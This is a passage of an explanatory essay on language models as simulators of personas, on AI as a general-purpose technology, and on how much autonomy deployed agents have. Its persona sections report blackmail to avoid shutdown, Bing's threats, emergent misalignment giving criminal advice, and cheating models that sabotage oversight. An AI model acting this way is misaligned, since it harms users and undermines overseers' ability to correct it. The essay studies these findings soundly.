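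The network as a whole had no consistent beliefs. Without prompting, it imitated each kind of author in about a third of its articles. Andreas concludes that such a model isn't any of these authors, but that people can easily make it write like one.

Andreas also describes an earlier experiment with real text, in which researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. One number inside the network tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and it matched the star rating of unseen film reviews 92 percent of the time. Raising or lowering that number changed the attitude expressed in the reviews the network wrote. But an attitude to a product is much simpler than a plan, and Andreas accepts that the evidence covers only a few narrow aspects of what people believe and want.

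### One prompt under two personas

Suppose a model has to continue this text: "The engineer says she will switch the computer off tonight. The computer replies". Suppose also that the model has learned about only two kinds of computer. An obliging one resists being switched off 2 percent of the time, and a rogue one resists 80 percent of the time. If *w* is the probability that this text is about a rogue computer, the chance that the reply resists is

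P(resists) = 0.80*w* + 0.02(1 − *w*)

If the text opens like an office helpdesk log, *w* might be 0.01, which makes the chance of resistance about 3 percent. If it opens like a thriller set on a spaceship, *w* might be 0.9, and the chance is about 72 percent. The network is the same in both cases, but someone who read only the thriller would say that the computer wanted to survive, and someone who read only the log would say that it didn't mind. Omohundro's chess robot, by contrast, would have reason to resist no matter how the text began.

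A conversation can go wrong because each reply becomes part of the text that the model continues. If the helpdesk computer happens to give one of its rare resisting replies, the calculated probability that it is a rogue rises from 1 percent to about 29 percent, so it is much more likely to resist in its next reply too.

Researchers have measured a similar effect on truthfulness. Andreas reports a test of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. The model answered about 38 percent truthfully after an ordinary opening, 58 percent after one that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20 percent after one that contained conspiracy theories. Neither of the last two openings contained any answers. The model still got 42 percent wrong with the professor opening, so choosing a better character doesn't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

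### Role play and the early chatbots

Before language models became popular, safety researchers mostly discussed three designs: an agent that pursues a goal unaided, a "genie" that carries out an order and waits for the next, and an "oracle" that answers questions. As the blog Astral Codex Ten recounts, the pseudonymous writer Janus argued in the September 2022 essay *Simulators* that models like GPT-3 were simulators, distinct from all three designs. Janus called the characters they produce simulacra.

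*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, *Nature*, November 2023) applies these terms to chatbots. To make a simple chatbot, developers put hidden text before the user's first message. This text describes a helpful assistant and gives a sample of its conversation, and the model continues the script. Developers usually also train the model further, which makes the assistant its default character and reduces the need for the script.

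Shanahan and colleagues think the model keeps open a range of possible characters, which the conversation narrows, rather than settling on one in advance as an actor would. They compare it to a player in a game of twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object gives answers that fit its earlier ones, without having chosen an object, and at the end names something that fits them all. If the user regenerates the final reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object, which couldn't happen if it had chosen one at the start.

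The imitation view explains some behaviour of early chatbots better than the other two positions do. In February 2023 Microsoft added a version of GPT-4 to its Bing search engine. The chatbot threatened one user with blackmail, declared its love for another, and told a third that it would probably choose its own survival over his. A fault in a search tool should produce bad results, but it wouldn't explain threats or declarations of love. A system with one goal of its own should pursue it with every user, but most Bing users got ordinary answers. Shanahan and colleagues point out that love triangles and murderous computers are both stock plots, so the training text contains plenty of each. A long, strange conversation can lead the model to act one out.

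They give the same explanation for "jailbreaks", in which users talk a chatbot into breaking its rules. In their view a model has no true voice of its own, so a jailbreak shows that the model can produce nasty characters, but not that one was hiding behind the polite character all along.

A weakness of this account is that the internet contains almost every kind of character, so whatever a chatbot does, somebody can find a character who would have done it. A better test is whether training a model to show one of a character's traits also brings out the others.

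### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, for example, Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o a little further training, called fine-tuning, on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect they named emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, asked the copies 44 unrelated questions, and had another model grade the replies for malicious or illegal content. Copies trained on bad advice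 became broadly misaligned, and copies trained on good advice did not. When a user needed cash quickly, a copy trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that these models can still refuse openly harmful requests while giving worse answers to open-ended questions, so the effect differs from a jailbreak.

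If a model imitates people, it makes sense that training on flawed code made it broadly misaligned, because someone who slips flaws into a customer's code is probably untrustworthy in other ways too. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an experiment that supports this explanation. Researchers trained a model on the same code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully. Since the code was the same in both cases, the difference must come from what the request implied about whoever wrote the code.

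Wang and colleagues also looked for the change inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that breaks a model's internal activity into patterns called features. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after the bad training. They then added each one to the original GPT-4o's internal activity and kept the ten that did most to make its answers malicious.

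The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them less malicious. Its activity rose when only 5 percent of the training answers were bad, before the 44 questions revealed any misalignment.

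Repairing the damage took very little training. Fine-tuning the model on 120 examples of secure code left 0.1 percent of its answers misaligned, and the same amount of good health advice left 0.5 percent. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that the bad training had also weakened some other features, and that restoring them made the model behave well again. Both findings suggest that the original assistant was still available and that the training had mostly changed which character the model produced.

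Many of the ten features concern sarcasm, satire or fiction, so part of the effect may be a change of tone rather than of character. People also have to interpret the features. For example, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes selecting features by hand and favouring those associated with harmful content, deception or mockery, which makes a villainous persona easier to find. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing features for their effect before interpreting them.

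Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment also varies from question to question, and that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helps to predict how it will answer afterwards. So the model's earlier training partly determines the outcome, as the persona account predicts, though other accounts could also explain this. All these experiments score written answers and do not show whether a model that recommends robbing a bank would work toward robbing one.

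### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic turned these ideas into a general account in February 2026. In their persona selection model, a language model first learns to simulate many characters by predicting text. Later training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. On this account, one should predict a chatbot's behavior by asking what the Assistant is like, and the effect of a training example by asking what sort of person would have given the answer it contains.

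Their evidence includes two odd responses from Claude models. A model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing "a navy blue blazer with a red tie". In another test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, stopping after the words "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Anthropic's training rewarded an interest in paperclips. The model gave the secret goal that an AI usually has in stories.

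They also cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues, who added descriptions of badly behaved AI to a model's early training text and found that the finished assistant behaved worse. Adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. This is stronger evidence than the paperclip example because the researchers changed the text and observed the effect.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior the Assistant's character explains. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the characters and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction, which wears the Assistant as a mask and has its own purposes. In between, the network might contain a simple mechanism that switches between characters toward a result none of them seeks. For example, if a company trains a chatbot to keep people talking, the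 network could learn to change character whenever a user seems bored. The chatbot would then pursue users' attention even if none of its characters cared about attention.

One of their experiments counts against the purest version of the operating system view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the model must solve a problem about dice, and if it lands tails, it must write a program for poisoning a city's water. The message stops just before the result, and the model has to continue it. Claude wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Before its later training, the same network typically gave the two results about equal probability across 50 versions of the test.

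The network was predicting the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text that wasn't the Assistant's. The network might have acquired those preferences itself, or the Assistant's traits might carry over into every character the network produces. Marks and colleagues say their evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct.

### Goals that no writer had

Most of the role-play account concerns models trained mainly to predict text. Shanahan and colleagues warned in 2023 that the distinction between the simulator and its characters might break down after reinforcement learning. Developers have since used much more reinforcement learning, including on long tasks. Marks and colleagues accept that the goal-directedness of a program like AlphaZero, which had no human games to imitate, can't come from a persona. It is an open question whether training that starts from a language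 model can also produce goal-directedness that doesn't come from a persona.

Marks and colleagues expect training to adapt the characters a model already has rather than build a new source of goals from nothing, because adapting them is easier. They compare this to evolution, which made wings, flippers and hands by modifying the same forelimb bones.

Wang and colleagues' experiments offer some support for this view. They used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, for giving wrong answers. It too became broadly misaligned, and sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" in its reasoning. Because a reward is only a number and carries far less information than an example answer, Wang and colleagues suggest that the training made use of a character the model had already learned.

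But o3-mini was answering single questions. Suppose that developers instead reward a system for finishing software projects that take hundreds of steps, and it learns methods found in no human writing. The system might still talk like a helpful assistant, but no one could predict what it would do at step 300 from the assistant's character. Wang and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks. They found no broad misalignment on their usual questions, but more deception and more sabotage of oversight. The toxic persona feature was also more active, so this result doesn't clearly separate the two explanations.

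Marks and colleagues expect that much larger amounts of later training will create more opportunities for goals that belong to no persona. They add, as an impression rather than a measurement, that their account did not become worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when such training grew substantially. Researchers could test for such goals by giving a system the same long task with instructions that describe very different characters. If it kept pursuing the same unrequested goal whichever character it was given, that goal would be hard to attribute to any of them.

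### Characters that can act

The other main objection, which Shanahan and colleagues raise themselves, is that the distinction between acting for oneself and playing someone who does makes no difference to the victim. If a chatbot with access to email persuades someone to send money to a real bank account, that person loses the money even if the chatbot was only playing a swindler. They say that once role play has effects in the world, the distinction "starts to look a little moot".

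*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes tests in which models from several companies, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. A model might do this because it wants to survive, or because it is continuing a familiar story about a computer that does. In a real office, the engineer would receive the same email either way. And if nobody had asked for that story, the model would still be pursuing a goal that no user or developer gave it.

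The distinction still matters for preventing the harm. If the blackmail comes from stories in the training text, developers can change that text, as Tice and colleagues did, or write instructions that suggest a different character. If it comes from rewards for finishing tasks, they have to change the rewards, and changing the stories may not help much.

It also affects how long the trouble is likely to last. A role that arose in one conversation should disappear when the next one starts from the original instructions. But an agent's scaffolding often saves notes between sessions, and those notes can preserve the role. Shanahan and colleagues mention a similar use of notes in the game of twenty questions, where a chatbot that wrote down its object in a hidden note at the start would be committed to it for the rest of the game.

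## Whether AI meets the economists' tests

Economists' three tests for a general-purpose technology are whether it is widely used, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. None of these depends on whether a language model or its persona wants anything. There is already good evidence that AI meets the first two. The third is much harder to establish, as it was for electricity.

### Tasks that AI could speed up

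The first studies estimated where language models might be useful, because few firms were using them yet. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) used a United States government database that breaks occupations into tasks. They called a task "exposed" if a language model, alone or with software built around it, could at least halve the time a person needs for it without lowering the quality. For a travel agent, drafting an itinerary might be exposed, but meeting a client at the airport would not be. Both people and GPT-4 rated the tasks.

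"GPTs are GPTs" estimated that large language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 percent of American workers, and at least half the tasks of about 19 percent. With a model alone, workers could do about 15 percent of all tasks significantly faster. That share would rise to around half with suitable software built around the model.

The four researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, rated what might be possible and did not predict when firms would adopt it. Later evidence shows some of that potential turning into use. PPC Land's *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology* mentions an analysis of chatbot conversations from December 2024 and January 2025, in which 36 percent of occupations used AI for at least a quarter of their tasks. But a few bookkeepers could put bookkeeping in that group even if most bookkeepers never used a chatbot.

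### How many firms and people use AI

The best regular figures on AI use by American firms come from a Census Bureau survey sent to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether they used AI in "producing goods or services". *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share answering yes grew by 3.9 percentage points, or 68 percent, in the year to September 2025, which puts it a little under 10 percent. The Bureau then changed the question to cover "any of its business functions", which would include a builder using a chatbot to draft letters, and the share rose above 17 percent. In manufacturing, reported use more than doubled between the old series and the new one, so combining the two would show a boom that mostly reflects the change in wording.

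Under the broader question, the share rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to the table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that an executive order led the Bureau to change the wording again, and from 19 October it asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The first two results under the new wording were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the new name has not obviously confused people.

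Other surveys from around the end of 2025 give very different numbers:

| Who answered | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms (Census Bureau) | Firms using AI in any business function | 18% |
| Firms (Census Bureau) | The same, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Individuals (Real-Time Population Survey) | Workers using generative AI, which produces text, images or code, at work | 41% |
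| Executives (Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta) | Workforce employed at firms that use AI | 78% |

Part of the spread comes from whether estimates count firms or workers. Firms with at least 250 employees make up under 1 percent of American firms but employ 56 percent of the workforce, and they use AI the most. If a town has nine shops with five workers each and one factory with 455, and only the factory uses AI, then 10 percent of the town's employers use AI, but 91 percent of its workers have an employer that does.

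Allen thinks the estimates probably disagree mainly because the surveys differ in what they count and whom they sample. The table's second row, from the Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), makes that less certain, because weighting the Bureau's own answers by employment raises the share only from 18 to 32 percent, still far below 78. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from how the questions are asked and who answers them. Allen also suggests that senior managers may now feel pressure to report that they use AI.

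The larger figures also include people and firms that use AI only lightly. Only 12 percent of workers in the individual survey had used generative AI every day in the previous week. Among the executives, 35 percent said they used AI for up to an hour a week. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of 2,473 alumni of a Goldman Sachs training programme, who are not typical small business owners. Even in this group, 86 percent used AI but only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations.

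Multi-step agents have spread less than AI in general. In *The state of AI in 2026*, an August report from the consultancy McKinsey, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) found that 40 percent of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* adds that the survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 nations, and that no business function had a higher share than IT, where 12 percent of respondents were scaling agents, compared with 3 percent in manufacturing. Most organisations that report scaling agents therefore seem to do so in only a few departments.

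Consumers have adopted AI faster. OpenAI said in December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying customers (Mediasat, *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents*, 2026). In August 2024 it had about 200 million weekly users. These are the company's own counts, and a weekly user may have asked only one question. Still, the first mark requires only that a technology spread to most sectors, and AI plainly has.

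### Better models and cheaper answers

Any single test of AI stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, deals with this by combining many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index treats a model's score on a test as depending on the gap between the model's capability *C* and the test's difficulty *D*:

score ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

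The number *a* sets how sharply scores rise on that test as models improve. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Epoch fits the formula to all the scores together, which lets it compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests.

On Epoch's figures, the best model's score rose from 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4) to 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Progress has been faster since 2024. But the points have no natural unit, so they don't show how much more useful a model has become. The index also omits whatever the tests leave out, such as the judgement a lawyer needs to prepare a filing.

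The second mark also covers users' costs. Companies charge for language models by the token, and in 2025 Epoch compared what it cost at different dates to reach a fixed score on a test. The price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, depending on the test and the score. By that measure, AI has become cheaper far faster than electricity ever did.

The price of a finished job can rise even as the price per token falls. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and answers a question about a contract in 2,000 tokens, for a total of two cents. A later model costs only $1 per million tokens, but it reasons at length, searches the firm's files and checks its own work, using 200,000 tokens. The price per token has fallen by 90%, but the job now costs 20 cents. The second answer may be much better, in which case the customer has bought a different product rather than paid more for the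 old one. But a firm that budgeted from the token price would still get a higher bill than it expected. Tinkoff and colleagues describe organisations as "coming to grips with the costs of AI". Allen notes that research on how many tokens customers use, and at what price, is still at an early stage.

AI meets both versions of the second test, since answers of the same quality keep getting cheaper. It is less clear how much that lowers the cost of running a business.

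### Further inventions

In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) explain why the third mark matters most for growth by comparing the light bulb with the dynamo, a machine that generates electric current. The light bulb raised output per hour while people were installing it. Once everybody had one, output per hour stayed higher, but the light bulb no longer made it grow. The dynamo kept leading to new products and new ways of organising work, so its effect on growth lasted much longer. They also consider inventions that improve research itself, such as the microscope. They think generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope, but expect its integration into the economy to take a long time.

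*Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* (Calvino, Haerle and Liu, 2025), a working paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, concludes that generative AI "appears to exhibit" all three marks and has considerable potential to qualify. Patents are one way to look for further inventions, and PPC Land summarises the paper's patent evidence. Generative AI patents appeared in more than 21 areas of use, with 32,780 applications in software and 5,994 in life and medical sciences. More than 80 percent of those from 2010 to 2020 were cited by another patent within three years, and patents in 34 fields of technology cited those published in 2018.

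A patent citation is some sign that a later inventor built on earlier work. But the 80 percent figure is hard to interpret without the rate for ordinary patents of the same age. A generative AI patent from 2018 also predates ChatGPT. The evidence therefore suggests that the wider field was already contributing to other technologies, but it doesn't show how much today's language models are adding.

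Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022), in *Could machine learning be a general purpose technology?*, used online job advertisements instead of patents. Employers advertise for skills in a technology while it is still young, so advertisements from many industries, especially for research jobs, can signal earlier than patents that the technology may be general-purpose. Among the emerging technologies they compared, they judged a cluster of machine learning and related data science technologies relatively likely to qualify. The study also predates ChatGPT, and job advertisements show what employers hope to do rather than what they have done.

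AI has had the most time to produce something new in software, and the results there are mixed. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted the full range of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180 percent more "commits" (recorded bundles of changes). They worked on 50 percent more projects but put out only 30 percent more finished releases.

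The shortfall arises because people still review the code and decide when to release it. Demirer and colleagues describe each stage of production as a combination of what AI supplies and what people do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two inputs have equal weight, output at one stage is

*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

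where *A* is the code coming in and *H* is the human effort applied to it. With both equal to 1, output is 1. If AI raises *A* to 2.8 and the reviewers work as before, output rises to about 1.24. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it only to 1.26. The equal weights are just for illustration, but any weights lead to a ceiling.

They also checked four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. Either the extra apps are poor or customers have not found them yet, and the data don't show which. The study leaves out software that firms build for themselves, which is where a hospital or warehouse might first do something new with AI. A count of apps is also a crude measure of invention, since one new drug could matter more than 10,000 apps. So AI probably has the third mark,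 but economists have so far seen it more in patents and job advertisements than in products people use.

### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

A weak result after four years would not have counted against electricity, which took decades to spread through factories. Paul David, whose history of electrification Narayanan and Kapoor cite, found in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, 17 years after Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York. Their share passed half only around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged over the next decade. David attributed roughly half of that acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

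He gave several reasons for the wait. Factories built around steam and water power still worked, and their owners saw no point in scrapping them early. Electricity from power companies was expensive at first. The largest gains came once each machine had its own motor. This also allowed lighter, single-storey buildings, but people had to learn how to design them. Much of the benefit therefore came from new buildings and new habits that the motor made possible.

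The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson generalized this pattern as the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm with 100 employees handles 100 orders a day. It assigns ten of them to redesign the work around AI for a year, while the other 90 handle 90 orders a day. Measured productivity falls by a tenth. The next year all 100 are back and handle 120 orders a day, so measured productivity jumps by a third. Both figures are misleading, because in the first year the firm also produced a better way of working, which national statistics mostly don't count as output, and part of the second year's gain is a return on that uncounted investment. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

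In their 2021 paper they estimated that counting such investments in computer hardware and software would have put American productivity almost 16 percent above the official level by the end of 2017. The adjustment shows that the hidden investment can be large. But promoters of any disappointing technology can use the J-curve as an excuse by saying that the dip comes first. The curve supports an optimistic forecast only where firms are redesigning their work. Since 15 percent of Goldman's alumni reported full integration, many firms may not have started that expensive redesign.

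### Whether AI is spreading faster

AI has initially spread faster than personal computers or the internet did. About 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. Personal computers had reached about 20 percent three years after IBM's first model, and the internet had reached about 20 percent two years after it opened to commercial traffic. Facebook needed about eight and a half years to gain a billion users, more than twice as long as ChatGPT, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

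The comparison favors AI because AI could spread through infrastructure that earlier technologies had already put in place. A household in 1900 needed a nearby power station, a cable down the street and wiring in the walls to get electricity, whereas a ChatGPT user in 2022 could use the basic service for free on a phone they already owned. The starting date is also debatable. Researchers had been building neural networks for decades before 2022, and counting from the first of them would make AI's adoption look very slow.

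Whether firms are adopting AI faster than they adopted electricity depends on the measure. If use kept rising at the rate of the past year, half of American firms would be using AI by late 2029, seven years after ChatGPT. Electric motors took nearly 40 years to reach half of factory power. But David's figure is for electricity's share of the power used, while the Census Bureau counts any firm that used AI even once in two weeks. A closer equivalent is AI's share of working hours, for which Narayanan and Kapoor cite a range of 0.5 to 3.5 percent in August 2024. That is similar to electricity's share of factory power in the 1890s, although AI reached it much sooner. People have clearly been quicker to try AI, and perhaps quicker to depend on it, but confirming that they depend on it sooner would require newer figures on hours.

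### A technology or a large technical system

Simone Vannuccini and Ekaterina Prytkova, economists of innovation, doubt that the three marks are the right test. In *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?* (2021) they argue that AI is better described as a large technical system. The term comes from the historian Thomas Hughes, who used it for electric power networks. Such a system has many interdependent parts, including equipment, companies and rules. AI needs learning software, data and specialised computing hardware, none of which is much use alone.

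The description directs attention to whatever part is lagging, which Hughes called a "reverse salient", after a section of an advancing army's line that has fallen behind. Early power stations supplied direct current, which couldn't be sent far without heavy losses, so the industry grew slowly beyond city centres until engineers developed alternating current. Similarly, better software might achieve little for a while if data centres couldn't get enough power. The companies that control the scarce part would also have much influence over everyone else, which a count of adopters wouldn't measure.

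This is a fair criticism of the adoption figures, because it is unclear what they measure. The Census Bureau's examples of AI used to range from voice recognition to virtual agents, and Goldfarb and colleagues identified a cluster of technologies. A bank that has screened payments with machine learning since 2015 and a florist who started using ChatGPT last week both count as "AI users". But the objection doesn't rule out putting AI in the same class as electricity, which was Hughes's main example of a large technical system and was also a general-purpose technology. The first term describes how a technology is built and run, and the second describes what it does for the rest of the economy.

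### AI that installs itself

Unlike a dynamo, which could not redesign a factory, an AI system might do some of the equivalent work by reading a firm's records, connecting its software and rewriting its procedures. An OECD paper, *The impact of Artificial Intelligence on productivity, distribution and growth* (2024), credits AI with a "unique capacity for autonomy and self-improvement" that could speed up innovation. If AI did most of the redesigning, firms would need to divert fewer employees to the work, and the dip in the J-curve would be shorter and shallower.

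Some delays would remain. The owner of a working steam plant waited because replacing it was expensive, and advice from an AI system wouldn't have changed that. Firms also have to decide what to trust a system with. According to Mediasat, OpenAI's "dots", personal agents that can sign in to websites and make purchases, need the user's permission to sign in and confirmation for every payment. Removing such checks would save time, but customers, insurers and regulators will want evidence first, and some of it takes years to collect. The software results also suggest that when AI speeds up one stage, work piles up at the next.

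If AI had begun to install itself, small firms, which mostly lack IT departments and can't pay for consultants, should be catching up with large ones. In McKinsey's survey, though, large organisations moved ahead in using agents while smaller ones stood still. The Census figures that Willison charts show a similar gap in AI use generally. Use among firms with 250 or more employees rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to about 40 percent in October. Among smaller firms, those with one to four employees used AI slightly more than those with five to nineteen. The differences are small, but they fit the idea that the obstacle is reorganising people, because a firm of three has little to reorganise.

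A system that installed itself would be a multi-step agent, and probably a goal-directed one, since each firm's records are disorganized in different ways. It still wouldn't need goals of its own, and even if AI indisputably passed all three tests, that wouldn't show whether it had such goals.

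## How much deployed systems do on their own

A company can sell a product as an agent even if its customers mostly ask it questions. To find out how far AI has moved from answering to acting, researchers have looked at what users request, how many steps systems take before a person steps in, and how long a task the systems can finish. Much of this evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which hold the usage records but also sell the products.

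### What people ask for

The largest study of requests is Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues' *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), which covers messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans from May 2024 to June 2025. It sorts them into "asking" for information or advice, "doing" (requesting a piece of work), and "expressing" a thought or feeling. UNU's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* gives the shares as 49 percent asking, 40 percent doing and 11 percent expressing. Among work-related messages, 56 percent were doing.

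The "Doing" category in this study includes tasks in which the chatbot takes no action itself, such as rewriting an email in a more formal tone. This is still tool AI, because the chatbot returns the text and the user decides whether to send it. In about two thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied.

Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular study of how people use its Claude models, makes a similar distinction between automation and augmentation. A conversation counts as automation if the user asks Claude to complete a task with little or no further input, and as augmentation if the two work together, for example when a user learns something or improves a draft over several exchanges. In September 2025, Anthropic classed about 50 percent of use on its Claude.ai website as automation, compared with 77 percent among businesses that connect their own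 software directly to the model. In the January 2026 edition, augmentation made up just over half of conversations on the website. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that augmentation had risen slightly both on the website and among those businesses. Models improved considerably over those months, but people using the website did not hand over a larger share of their tasks.

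Meanwhile, many users were moving to other products. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) reports that Claude sessions increasingly consist of long-running agentic tasks, many of them in Claude Code, a program that lets the model edit files and run commands. The typical chat that produced a blog post or article involved 13 exchanges between the user and Claude, while the typical Claude Code session that produced one involved a single prompt from the user.

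The same report rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than other conversations, and about two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more within the same kinds of task. Claude Code users choose more capable models, but a gap of 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared only conversations with its Sonnet models. So the software around a model affects how much people delegate to it, as well as what it can do.

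### Agents in everyday use

The best independent evidence on agents inside organisations comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in use or on trial. Of those systems, 68 percent took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47 percent took fewer than five.

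A builder might stop there because the chance of a mistake grows with the number of steps. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and one mistake spoils the job, it will finish a ten-step job correctly about 90 percent of the time, but a hundred-step job only about 37 percent. A person who checks the work every ten steps can catch a mistake before the agent builds on it.

Sixteen of the 20 teams also used structured workflows, which fix the order of the work in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It decides how to complete each step but can't change the order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so inside a sealed test environment. Other teams let agents read company systems but not change them.

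Pan and colleagues recruited respondents partly through their own professional networks, so their percentages may not hold for agents in general. The respondents were also describing systems built on 2025 models.

*The AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 prominent agents, rates their autonomy from Level 1 to Level 5. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines such a scale by the user's role, which runs from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. The Index puts chat agents at Levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at Levels 4 to 5. Enterprise agents are at Levels 1 to 2 while a firm is designing them and Levels 3 to 5 once it has deployed them. The Index relies on public information and correspondence with developers, so its ratings show how much autonomy a product permits. A firm can buy a Level 5 agent and still require an employee to approve everything it does.

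*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a February 2026 study by Anthropic, measured how long Claude Code works in actual use after a user's message before it stops, a stretch called a turn. According to the newsletter Latent Space, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. About one in a thousand turns lasted more than 42 minutes, although this figure had fallen somewhat since mid-January, perhaps because new users were bringing smaller tasks.

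New users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude almost twice as often. They had apparently stopped approving every action and started watching for problems, which moves them from approver toward observer on the five-level scale.

Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concluded that models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them, and called the difference a "deployment overhang". The short median turn is weak evidence for this, since many requests don't take long.

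### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what models could do if people left them alone. METR gives models a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and finds out or estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)*ᵏ*)

where *t* is the time the task takes a person and *k* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon.

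For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, METR first estimated a 50 percent horizon of nearly five hours and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes. These estimates imply a *k* of about 0.58, which means the model would complete roughly 70 percent of one-hour tasks and 30 percent of twenty-hour tasks. A manager who can accept one failure in five could assign tasks of up to about 27 minutes, less than a tenth of the 50 percent horizon. Even tasks of that length may be too long where a failure is expensive or hard to notice.

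The horizon measures a task's difficulty by the hours it would take a human, though people often misread it as the time a model spends working. The model may finish much sooner. Anthropic gives this as one reason not to compare METR's five hours with the 42 minutes of its longest turns. Another reason is that METR tests models without interruptions or real consequences.

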